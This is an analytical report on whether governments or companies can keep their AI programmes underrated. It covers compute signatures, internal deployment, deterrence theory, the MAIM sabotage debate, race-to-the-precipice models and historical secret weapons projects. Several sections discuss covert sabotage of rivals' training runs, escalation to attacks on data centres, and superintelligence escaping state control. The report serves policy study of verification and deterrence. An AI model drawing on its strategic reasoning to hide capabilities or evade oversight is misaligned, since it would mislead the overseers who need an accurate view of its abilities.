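# Could a state or firm hide how advanced its AI is? The history and feasibility of low-visibility AI programmes

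## What does it mean to keep an AI programme underrated?

An AI programme is an organised effort by a company or government to build and use artificial intelligence. It is underrated when its real capability is well above what observers believe. This can be true of a laboratory nobody has heard of, or of a famous company whose best system no outsider has tried. It matters in practice because observers act on their beliefs. A state that thinks a rival is two years behind has less reason to speed up its own work or demand inspections, which gives the rival strategic room, meaning time and freedom of action before others respond.

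Whether an AI programme is underrated depends on who is judging it. Ministers may know exactly what a national laboratory has built while foreign agencies and the country's own citizens do not. Asking whether a programme can stay hidden therefore means asking which facts about it can stay hidden, and from whom.

### How a frontier model is made and used

An AI model is software that has learned its behaviour from data, and a frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes how developers make a frontier model.

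A developer first buys or rents chips. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, housed in a data centre, a building full of server racks with its own cooling and a large power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draw about 130 megawatts. While engineers prepare the machines, other staff collect and clean the data. In the main training run, called pre-training, the chips spend weeks or months processing billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During post-training, researchers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing but much more human labour. Engineers then add tools, filters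 and an interface.

At that point the developer can release the model to customers or keep it for its own staff. Internal deployment means using a model inside the developer's own organisation, before or without releasing it publicly.

Nearly every stage of an AI programme leaves traces. Chip purchases generate invoices and shipping records, data centres require construction sites and power lines, training runs give off heat, and research teams advertise jobs and publish papers. Releasing a product reveals the most, since anyone can then test it, while internal use leaves very little that outsiders can see.

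Intelligence agencies call such a trace a signature. ODNI's *MASINT* (2022), a primer from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines it as a set of characteristics that distinguishes one item or event from another. In its example, a street bike and a beach cruiser look much the same at a glance, but someone who measures their noise, weight and speed can tell which one has gone by. This report uses the word more broadly, for any trace by which outsiders can recognise an activity, including purchases and hiring. A signature can be easy to see but hard to interpret. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, an electricity company will notice a steady load of ten megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals draw similar loads, so the figure alone does not identify an AI site.

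The size of a programme is usually measured in compute, the processing power that trains or runs its models. Compute can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, so 100,000 of them working at 40% of that rate would take about a month to perform 10^26 FLOP.

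Another way is to count chips, which requires a common unit because chips differ. The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the one that the research group Epoch AI uses in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates of what the largest developers have at their disposal:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that real performance can differ from them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million operating worldwide.

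Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, has been improving roughly two- to sixfold a year. According to the same report, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. Legislators still use compute as a stand-in for capability because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold for the most advanced models is 10^25, according to the European Commission. A developer with unusually efficient methods could in principle have a very strong model below either threshold.

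### Four things that can be hidden

A state or firm can hide an AI programme's existence, its size, what its systems can do, and what they are for. It can hide some of these while others are visible, as a few invented cases show.

A state can hide that a programme exists at all. For example, a defence ministry could train models in a computing centre that the state budget lists under archives. Foreign analysts would underrate the programme completely because they wouldn't know it existed. But the ministry would still have to get chips from somewhere. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on the assumption that classified government programmes will probably have obtained their chips, at some stage, through channels that investigators can trace.

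The size of an AI programme can stay hidden even when the data centres it uses are publicly known. Suppose a cloud company owns a large data centre whose opening was covered in the local newspaper. If no outsider knows that a well-known laboratory rents nine-tenths of the machines, analysts will credit that laboratory only with the small site that carries its name. This can happen without any intent to conceal. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

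To see how an AI programme's capability can be underrated, imagine a laboratory whose building, payroll and chip count are public, and which sells a model that testers rank third in the world. Its staff have been working for five months with a successor, not yet public, that would rank first by a wide margin. Something close to this happens routinely. Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI already had a model with gold-medal results in the most prestigious mathematics competition and would not release it for months.

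Finally, a programme can hide its purpose. A state company might openly run a large cluster and say that its models forecast floods, which they do, while also using them to search for flaws in the software of foreign power grids. Observers could be right about the programme's existence, size and even general ability, and still miss the use that matters to them. Sometimes a programme's size can cast doubt on its stated purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which would look suspicious because the sum is so large for the task.

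Analysts constantly infer one of these facts from another, most often capability from size, so an error about the first carries over to the second. Capability is the hardest of the four to observe directly, since two identical buildings can hold models a generation apart.

### Concealment, understatement and ordinary secrecy

Concealment means hiding something from observers, such as a site, a chip stock or a test result. Understatement means letting observers believe, or leading them to believe, that a known programme is weaker than it is. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) makes a similar distinction in older terms, between denial, which blocks information, and deception, which causes a false belief. In practice the two go together, because a cover story survives only while the true facts stay hidden. Understatement is slightly broader than deception, since it includes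 saying nothing while others guess too low.

Most information is withheld for more ordinary reasons. Firms guard trade secrets and armies guard whatever they can, and outsiders underestimate them as an unplanned result. Delaney and Acharya write that the models behind the main chatbots spend months inside the company for safety testing and refinement, and that a firm also has a commercial reason to keep them there, since it has little wish to sell competitors the tools that speed up its own research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs, partly because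 the large one costs too much to serve and partly because competitors could also train on its outputs to copy it. This is a small sample of opinion, but the practice it describes would lead the public to underestimate the company even if the company had no intent to mislead.

A model can be underrated even when it is public. Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in the Korean article *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points on an index of standard tests, the same as its predecessor, and tied for fifth among 202 models. Reviewers, however, found it much better at long tasks and at using software. Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia, neither of whom is neutral, but a technology news site also concluded that the existing tests had failed to measure the progress.

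A gap between belief and reality is not enough to show that a programme is being kept underrated on purpose. According to Godson and Wirtz, a successful deception campaign needs an overall plan that specifies how the target should behave, coherent action by several departments, a false story that fits what the target already believes, channels to carry it, and feedback on whether the target has accepted it. For AI, strong evidence would be a document on what rivals ought to think, a ministry and a company giving out the same false account, or officials who follow foreign estimates and adjust the story in response. A record in which only poor results get out is a weaker sign of intent, because a firm with ordinary trade secrets keeps quiet about its failures as well as its successes. Forgoing sales and investment that a firm could have won by showing its best work also suggests intent, although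 the firm may just be short of chips to serve customers.

Evidence of the stronger kind rarely surfaces in time. Godson and Wirtz recount that after the First World War, some Germans hid weapons or machinery for private profit while officials ran coordinated schemes to evade the peace treaty. Allied inspectors knew of violations but found no convincing proof that they were coordinated, and their governments accepted the innocent explanations.

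The distinction also has some legal weight. California law lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A firm could therefore break the law by playing down a dangerous ability, but might not by staying silent about it.

### The opposite habit

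Exaggeration is also common, and there is a financial incentive for it. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission opened more than a dozen cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly inflated or invented AI capabilities, a practice known as "AI washing". Fortune (2025) reported a criminal case in which prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. They said its actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent".

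Serious developers have subtler ways to keep a programme underrated. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that companies' published scores were not comparable because the companies disclosed very little about the prompts, tools and settings behind them. A reader of the scores alone might conclude that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for programming tasks, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but Marie did not believe this.

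Firms that need customers and capital normally overstate how advanced their AI is, so an observer should treat a modest claim from one as unusual. But observers who have learned to discount boasts may also discount true ones, which can leave a programme underrated even after its developer has openly announced its strength.

### Who is watching, and what they see

Foreign intelligence services have the widest set of instruments. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists several, including signals intelligence (largely the interception of communications), imagery and the measurement of physical signatures. Satellites, interception and other tools that a state uses to watch another without its consent are called national technical means. Intelligence services also use spies and defectors. They can normally observe buildings, power supplies and movements of equipment quite well, but they learn about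 plans and test results only from a source or an intercept. The ODNI primer describes signature measurement as difficult to deceive because it records how things actually perform. That is persuasive for a missile but less so for an AI model, which can get better at programming without any change outside the building.

The home government can ask for access or make it a condition of its contracts. Fortune (2026) described a reported US arrangement in which officials examine a submitted model in a high-security environment for 30 days before release, while the company's own staff have limited access to it. The magazine noted that earlier proposals had often not covered internal deployment. A year earlier, Delaney and Acharya had written that US policymakers were "flying blind" about the abilities of unreleased models.

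Regulators see what the law requires firms to report. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The annotations in *AI Act Documents* show a gap in this rule, since the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In California, the regulator can know of dangers that the public does not. Developers publish a report when they make a model available to third parties, but they send a state office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

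Rival firms test each other's products, read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and often share suppliers. They are probably the best judges of what they see, because they know from their own work how hard a given result is to achieve. They learn about unreleased models mainly through talk, of which there is a fair amount. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting among the pressures against secrecy.

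Investors can see an AI firm's finances when it prepares to go public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, with the securities regulator on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from it compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, $131 billion on hand, and a core business plan of using AI to build better AI. Investors can learn a good deal from this about the programme's size and purpose, but much less about what the next model can do. A state programme has no shareholders and makes no such filing.

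The public learns about AI programmes from released products, company announcements, the press and independent analysts. The analysts often have to rely on estimates. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates this from power capacity and spending, and most of its ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. No comparable method exists for unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) sets out what developers would have to report about such models: their capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards around them, and who inside the company is in charge of them.

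## When does hiding strength pay, and when does it invite attack?

A state or firm that hides how advanced its AI is gains time, but strength that nobody knows about cannot deter an enemy or attract a customer. Governments have long faced this choice over secret weapons. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long worked out when a state should hide such a weapon and when it should show it. Their reasoning applies to AI, though not completely.

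### Secret weapons in peacetime

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them. Green and Long call those that may not "clandestine capabilities". Their earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example from the 1960s, when the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret so that the Soviets would not make the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed it, the Soviets made the submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

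Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal capabilities of this kind. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that in long peacetime rivalries, however, a state can gain politically by revealing its strength. Whether it benefits depends on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state has a substitute if it loses the capability) and the rival's responsiveness (how quickly and cheaply the rival could counter it). A state should hide a capability that it cannot replace and a rival could easily counter, but it can reveal one that is replaceable and that a rival would be slow to counter.

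Green and Long give examples of a strong case for hiding a capability and a strong case for revealing one. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing to disrupt the Soviet command system, including the control of nuclear forces. The United States kept it secret because it offered a large advantage in war and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. Disclosure risked less in this case because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence force disliked change and would have found new codes and procedures expensive.

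A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology was real and apparently fed them misleading technical information about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

Whether hiding strength pays also depends on timing. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that hiding a system delays a rival's response, while showing part of it may lead the rival to spend money on defences against something it only half understands. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by the think tank CSIS, identifies crises in which a state has reason to reveal what it had hidden, for instance to avoid using force or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A government could therefore hide how advanced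 its AI programme is for years, then demonstrate it during a confrontation.

### The same test for AI

By these two conditions, hiding strength makes sense for some parts of an AI programme but not for others. Suppose a ministry's model has found a hundred unknown flaws in the software that runs a rival's power grid. The rival can repair each flaw as soon as it learns of it, so the ministry should keep the list secret, much as the United States did with Canopy Wing.

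A general lead in AI is harder to classify, because a rival can't make the leader's model less capable by repairing anything on its own side. The rival can try to catch up by spending more, stealing the model or working harder on a method it now knows can succeed. It can also try to slow the leader through export controls, demands for inspection or sabotage. How fast it can do any of this depends on what it already has. A well-equipped laboratory six months behind could redirect its researchers within weeks, while a government with hardly any chips could do little, whatever it learned. By Green and Long's reasoning, the leader should hide its strength from the laboratory and might as well impress the government with it, but a public demonstration reaches both.

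A developer that produces a stronger model every few months loses little when rivals see the current one, because it will soon have a better one. It loses much more if they learn a training technique that nobody else has found. This may be one reason developers readily publish test scores but say little about how they achieved them.

### The price of looking weak

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if the United States launches a nuclear attack, but a rogue American general orders an attack before the Soviets have told anyone about it. Green and Long use the story to explain the main military drawback of secrecy, which is that a threat deters only those who know about it. A state whose AI could shut down an attacker's power grid would get no protection from that ability if the attacker thought the AI was mediocre. Announcing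 the ability might not help, since the attacker would suspect a bluff, and a demonstration could show the attacker which weaknesses to fix.

A state that hides its strength may also lose allies. Holmes (2020), a professor at the US Naval War College, argues in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that countries side with likely winners, so a state has reason to look like one. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War carried their missiles and antennas on the upper decks, in plain view, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The American technology was far better, but the ships looked less impressive.

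Secrecy also hides a capability from people who would have to include it in their plans. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many American players have no access to the most secret programmes. One wargamer called these "magic pixie dust", because the players must trust that they exist and will work. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its crew has never practised with it under realistic conditions. This is less of a problem for an AI developer whose staff use the model every day, although they will not try as many things with it as millions of customers would.

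A company that hides its strength mostly harms its own business. A firm like Anthropic, whose compute commitments far exceed its cash, needs customers and investors to believe that its models are among the best. It also needs researchers, who generally prefer to work where the best models are. A laboratory that looked second-rate would have to pay them more or tell them the truth before they joined, which would spread the secret. A state programme can operate without revenue, so the harm is mainly weaker deterrence and weaker alliances. Long-term understatement is therefore more plausible for a state, or for a firm with secure state funding, than for a company that has to keep raising money.

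### Deng's maxim

The Chinese phrase *taoguang yanghui*, usually translated as something like "hide your abilities and bide your time", seems to recommend hiding strength. Most writers attribute it to China's former leader Deng Xiaoping. ThinkIN China's *Taoguang Yanghui or not?* (2011) summarises a talk in which Zhang Qingmin of Peking University traced the phrase's role in foreign policy to the period after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when Deng wanted China to keep a low profile abroad.

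Foreign and Chinese writers have argued for years about what the phrase implies. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, described a generous reading, in which China concentrates on its economy and avoids frightening anyone, and a sinister one, in which it conceals its growing strength until the right moment to strike. It thought that China's recent conduct at sea, in space and in cyberspace supported the sinister reading. Yang (2011) rejected that reading in *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Yang translated the phrase literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity" and complained that a senior American diplomat had taken it to mean a sword hidden under the table.

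An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu cites the *Cihai*, a standard reference work, which defines the phrase as hiding one's talents and not letting them show. The article concludes that the phrase means avoiding ostentation and has nothing to do with covering up intentions or waiting for a comeback. But the definition plainly includes hiding ability, and it can't settle the dispute over the motive for doing so.

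China's public plans for AI fit Deng's advice poorly on either reading. Global Times' *Context, not history, matters for Deng's famous phrase* gives a version of the advice by Zhao Qizheng, a former head of the government's information office, which ends with "never claim leadership". Yet China published a national AI development plan in 2017, and its leading laboratories describe their ambitions in terms of a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030, as Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Arnold thinks the United States has probably watched Chinese AI closely since China published an industrial plan in 2015, so publicity may have drawn the attention that a low profile would avoid. Chinese firms also increasingly release models that anyone can download and test.

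The maxim is weak evidence that China is hiding a strong AI programme, particularly since the country has publicly announced that it intends to have one. China could still be understating its capabilities. Its plan for 2030 sets out what it wants, and a released model shows what one firm was willing to publish, but neither shows what a laboratory has kept to itself.

### A threat aimed at the leader

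Rivals who fear an AI programme could sabotage it as well as speed up their own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which any nuclear attack would have led to the attacker's own destruction.

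The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone had such AI might invent weapons too quickly for anyone to counter, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it goes well or badly.

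Hendrycks and colleagues then claim that a small lead could grow very fast through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and the other side might never catch up.

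Rivals must also be able to see the project and stop it. According to the paper, a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program would be enough for rivals to spy on most AI companies. Sabotage could start with covert tampering that worsens the results of a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants and, in the extreme, to missile strikes. The paper argues that moving a data centre deep underground would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders.

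Finally, every government has to know that the others reason this way. If a government expects rivals to wreck its project before it is finished, it has little to gain from starting. According to the paper, this deterrence already exists without any treaty.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the probability of each step in a version of the argument in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American work by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one analyst's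 guesses, but on these estimates the full sequence is unlikely even though each step is more likely than not.

Even a moderate chance of sabotage would give a leading state a reason to look weak. Under MAIM, a project is in danger when a rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so its safety depends on how advanced it looks rather than how advanced it is. Delaney notes in passing that if the United States expected to be sabotaged and then to give way, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Earlier theory on arms races supports this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one develop a weapon. In the model, how soon the strong state expects the weapon to be ready predicts preventive war better than the existence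 of the programme does. A programme that seems years from completion would then be relatively safe even if everyone knew about it.

But hiding can also make an attack more likely, if it fails. Take some invented figures. A rival attacks a programme it recognises as the leader with a probability of 40%, and a programme it thinks is weak with a probability of 2%. If it catches a leader hiding, it attacks with a probability of 60%, because the secrecy looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Let *d* be the chance that it discovers the truth before the programme is finished. The hidden programme's risk of attack is then

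0.60*d* + 0.02(1 − *d*)

This is below 40% only if the chance of discovery, *d*, is less than about 66%. Above that, the programme would have been safer in the open, even before counting lost customers and allies.

There is some reason to think rivals would treat a hidden programme more harshly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a state protected its project against sabotage and dismissed demands for transparency, others would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that rumours alone could cause alarm. The danger is greatest for a state that hides its results when rivals can see that it is hiding them.

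### Can rivals tell who is ahead?

All of this depends on what rivals can observe, and Arnold thinks MAIM's supporters are too optimistic about that. He raises four problems in his essay.

Arnold argues that states would watch the wrong things, because chips, data centres and total compute are easier to count than new algorithms, model designs or more efficient ways to learn from data, any of which could produce a large advance. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. He also worries that a breakthrough might take effect before an intelligence service had understood the first reports of it. Spies would have many targets, too. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models when he wrote, some of them at several sites, and Chinese firms with close ties to the state are probably harder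 to infiltrate than Western ones. Finally, he argues that spying can itself cause conflict. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the rival cannot know which of the two the spy was sent to learn.

A state can overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. In one of Arnold's scenarios, American analysts notice that China is stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a project that is really a national cloud-computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it is too late. Each side also knows that the other may attack out of fear, which gives it a reason to attack first.

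Arnold says understatement would be rational in this setting. China, for example, might spread false information to make the United States underestimate its progress, both to avoid sabotage and to win the race. He adds that this would weaken deterrence, especially if the United States recognised the information as false. He gives no evidence that any state has acted on this incentive. Hostile governments have so far done little that would create a strong incentive to hide progress. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, beyond export controls.

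MIRI's main criticism concerns red lines, the actions that are supposed to trigger a response. The essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them are that a state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and that the other side can see when it does. MIRI thinks fully automated AI research, the line Hendrycks has suggested, meets neither condition well. Models help human researchers a little more with each version, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Training a model to write better software also makes it better at AI research, even if nobody intends that. Engineers can also improve a model a good deal after training, in ways that even its developers do not fully foresee, and a foreign government would have to judge all these changes from a distance.

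MIRI also argues that the proposed remedy is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spies alone. But the threat is credible only if states can see when a rival crosses the line, and they need the inspections to see that. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would make it easier to catch a programme that rivals underestimate, since a large building is harder to play down than a test result. However, states would have to give up or delay many harmless uses of AI.

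Iskander Rehman challenges the same assumption in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, though he does not mention MAIM. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the US had lost its nuclear monopoly until they saw further evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence. He thinks people may recognise it only gradually, perhaps after arguing about whether it counts. If so, rivals could underrate a programme for some time after the evidence was available, even without any deception.

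Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but deny that it counts against MAIM in particular. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that an openly stated ladder of responses, together with inspection, would reduce the danger. They say that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to react. They also don't think red lines have to be exact. For example, American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has brought down the American power grid, even though nobody has specified exactly how destructive an attack would have to be.

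This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as policy, but it does not remove the incentive to understate capability. The same authors describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax" and think that well-resourced states can get at their secrets. If that is right, a laboratory cannot hide its strength from a capable intelligence service for long, and it gains little by trying. If laboratories become much more secure, hiding becomes easier and rivals find it harder to target their threats of sabotage. Hiding is therefore most useful when MAIM is least effective. Delaney lists a consequence that many security specialists would find strange: anyone who wants MAIM to succeed should prefer that AI companies stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing.

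### What the race models find

Competitors can also create danger without attacking each other, by taking fewer precautions to win. Economists and philosophers have modelled this danger to study whether competitors are safer when they know each other's strength.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest version, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success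 is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

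The risk is lowest here when teams do not know even their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners is worth the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams can be careful, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than every team being weak.

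This argument for secrecy depends on the assumptions. If *e* falls to 0.5 and *μ* to 1, openness is safer than private knowledge, because the chance of disaster is about 42% when teams know everyone's capability and about 56% when they know only their own. The comparison changes again with many teams or a wide spread of capability. The rule that the highest score always wins also ignores luck, which matters a great deal in research.

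Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model two states race, and if their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

P = e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures decisiveness, or how much a lead in performance counts. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 about 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

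Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the example the paper plots, with *μ* = 1.44 and strong enmity, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at *m* = 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, but states that learn they are close take more risks. If luck plays a large part, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so the calming effect is stronger. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but a government that has just spent billions on a laboratory is unlikely to know nothing about its own progress.

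The implications for AI depend on how decisive a lead would be, which nobody knows. Supporters of MAIM think a small lead could become permanent, which implies a high *m* and makes openness look dangerous. If laboratories continue to overtake one another, *m* is lower and openness looks safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness tends to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works.

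The paper's historical examples are useful, but they were chosen to illustrate its model and do not test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959, and the United States built missiles as though it were behind. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet exaggeration had prompted the competition it was meant to discourage. In the space race, American officials underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite a low priority. Being underestimated gave the Soviets strategic room until their public success with Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later.

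The paper also uses South Africa as an example, which secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. That case fits the model less well, because the model is about two states competing for the same prize, and neither superpower was racing South Africa for anything.

A visible lead may also provoke rivals less than leaders fear. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, finds that when hostility is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

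None of these models quite describes an underrated programme. In the versions with private knowledge, each side is uncertain about the other but knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is, so nobody is systematically wrong, whereas understatement works by misleading one side. Its effect on safety would depend on how weak the leader looks. If rivals think the leader is far behind them, they can relax and take precautions. But if a state with a commanding lead appears only slightly ahead, its rivals may think they can still win and cut corners, when an honest display would have persuaded them to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this matters most when the loser's tests are dangerous too, because then even a team with no real chance of winning can cause the disaster.

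## Which large secret technology projects stayed underrated?

Governments have often had to guess a rival's strength from little evidence. Five projects whose records are now largely open show how long such guesses can stay wrong: Germany's rearmament between the world wars, the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, the Manhattan Project, the British discovery of public-key cryptography, and the F-117 stealth aircraft. Outsiders had to rely on spies, attachés, intercepted messages or newspapers because they had no right to inspect the projects. Germany was a partial exception. Allied inspectors could visit German factories and barracks until January 1927, but they had no rights in the Soviet Union, where the German army did much of its forbidden training, and almost none in Germany afterwards.

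### Germany rearms

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men, with no tanks, military aircraft or poison gas. From the early 1920s the army evaded these limits with Soviet help. It trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank commanders near Kazan, tested gas at a third Soviet site, and paid for much of this from hidden funds. In 1928 the German cabinet approved a secret arms programme worth 350 million marks, which parliament did not oversee.

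The army hid all this from German politicians as well as from the Allies, and the politicians found out partly from a foreign newspaper. *The Weimar Years* (McDonough, 2023) recounts how Frederick Voigt, the Manchester Guardian's Berlin correspondent, broke the story on 3 December 1926. Voigt reported that the aircraft maker Junkers had agreed with the Soviet government to build military aircraft factories, and that there were plans for chemical plants to make poison gas for both countries. Thirteen days later Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, told parliament about the cooperation between the two armies. *The Weimar Republic*, a chronology by Weimarer Republik, lists his speech as a scandal. The following year a film company went bankrupt, and its accounts exposed one of the navy's secret funds.

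Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, compared what British and French officers reported about Germany with what German documents later showed. They tentatively concluded that attachés and ordinary intelligence work had been as reliable as the inspectors, and that Germany did not increase its evasions after the inspectors left.

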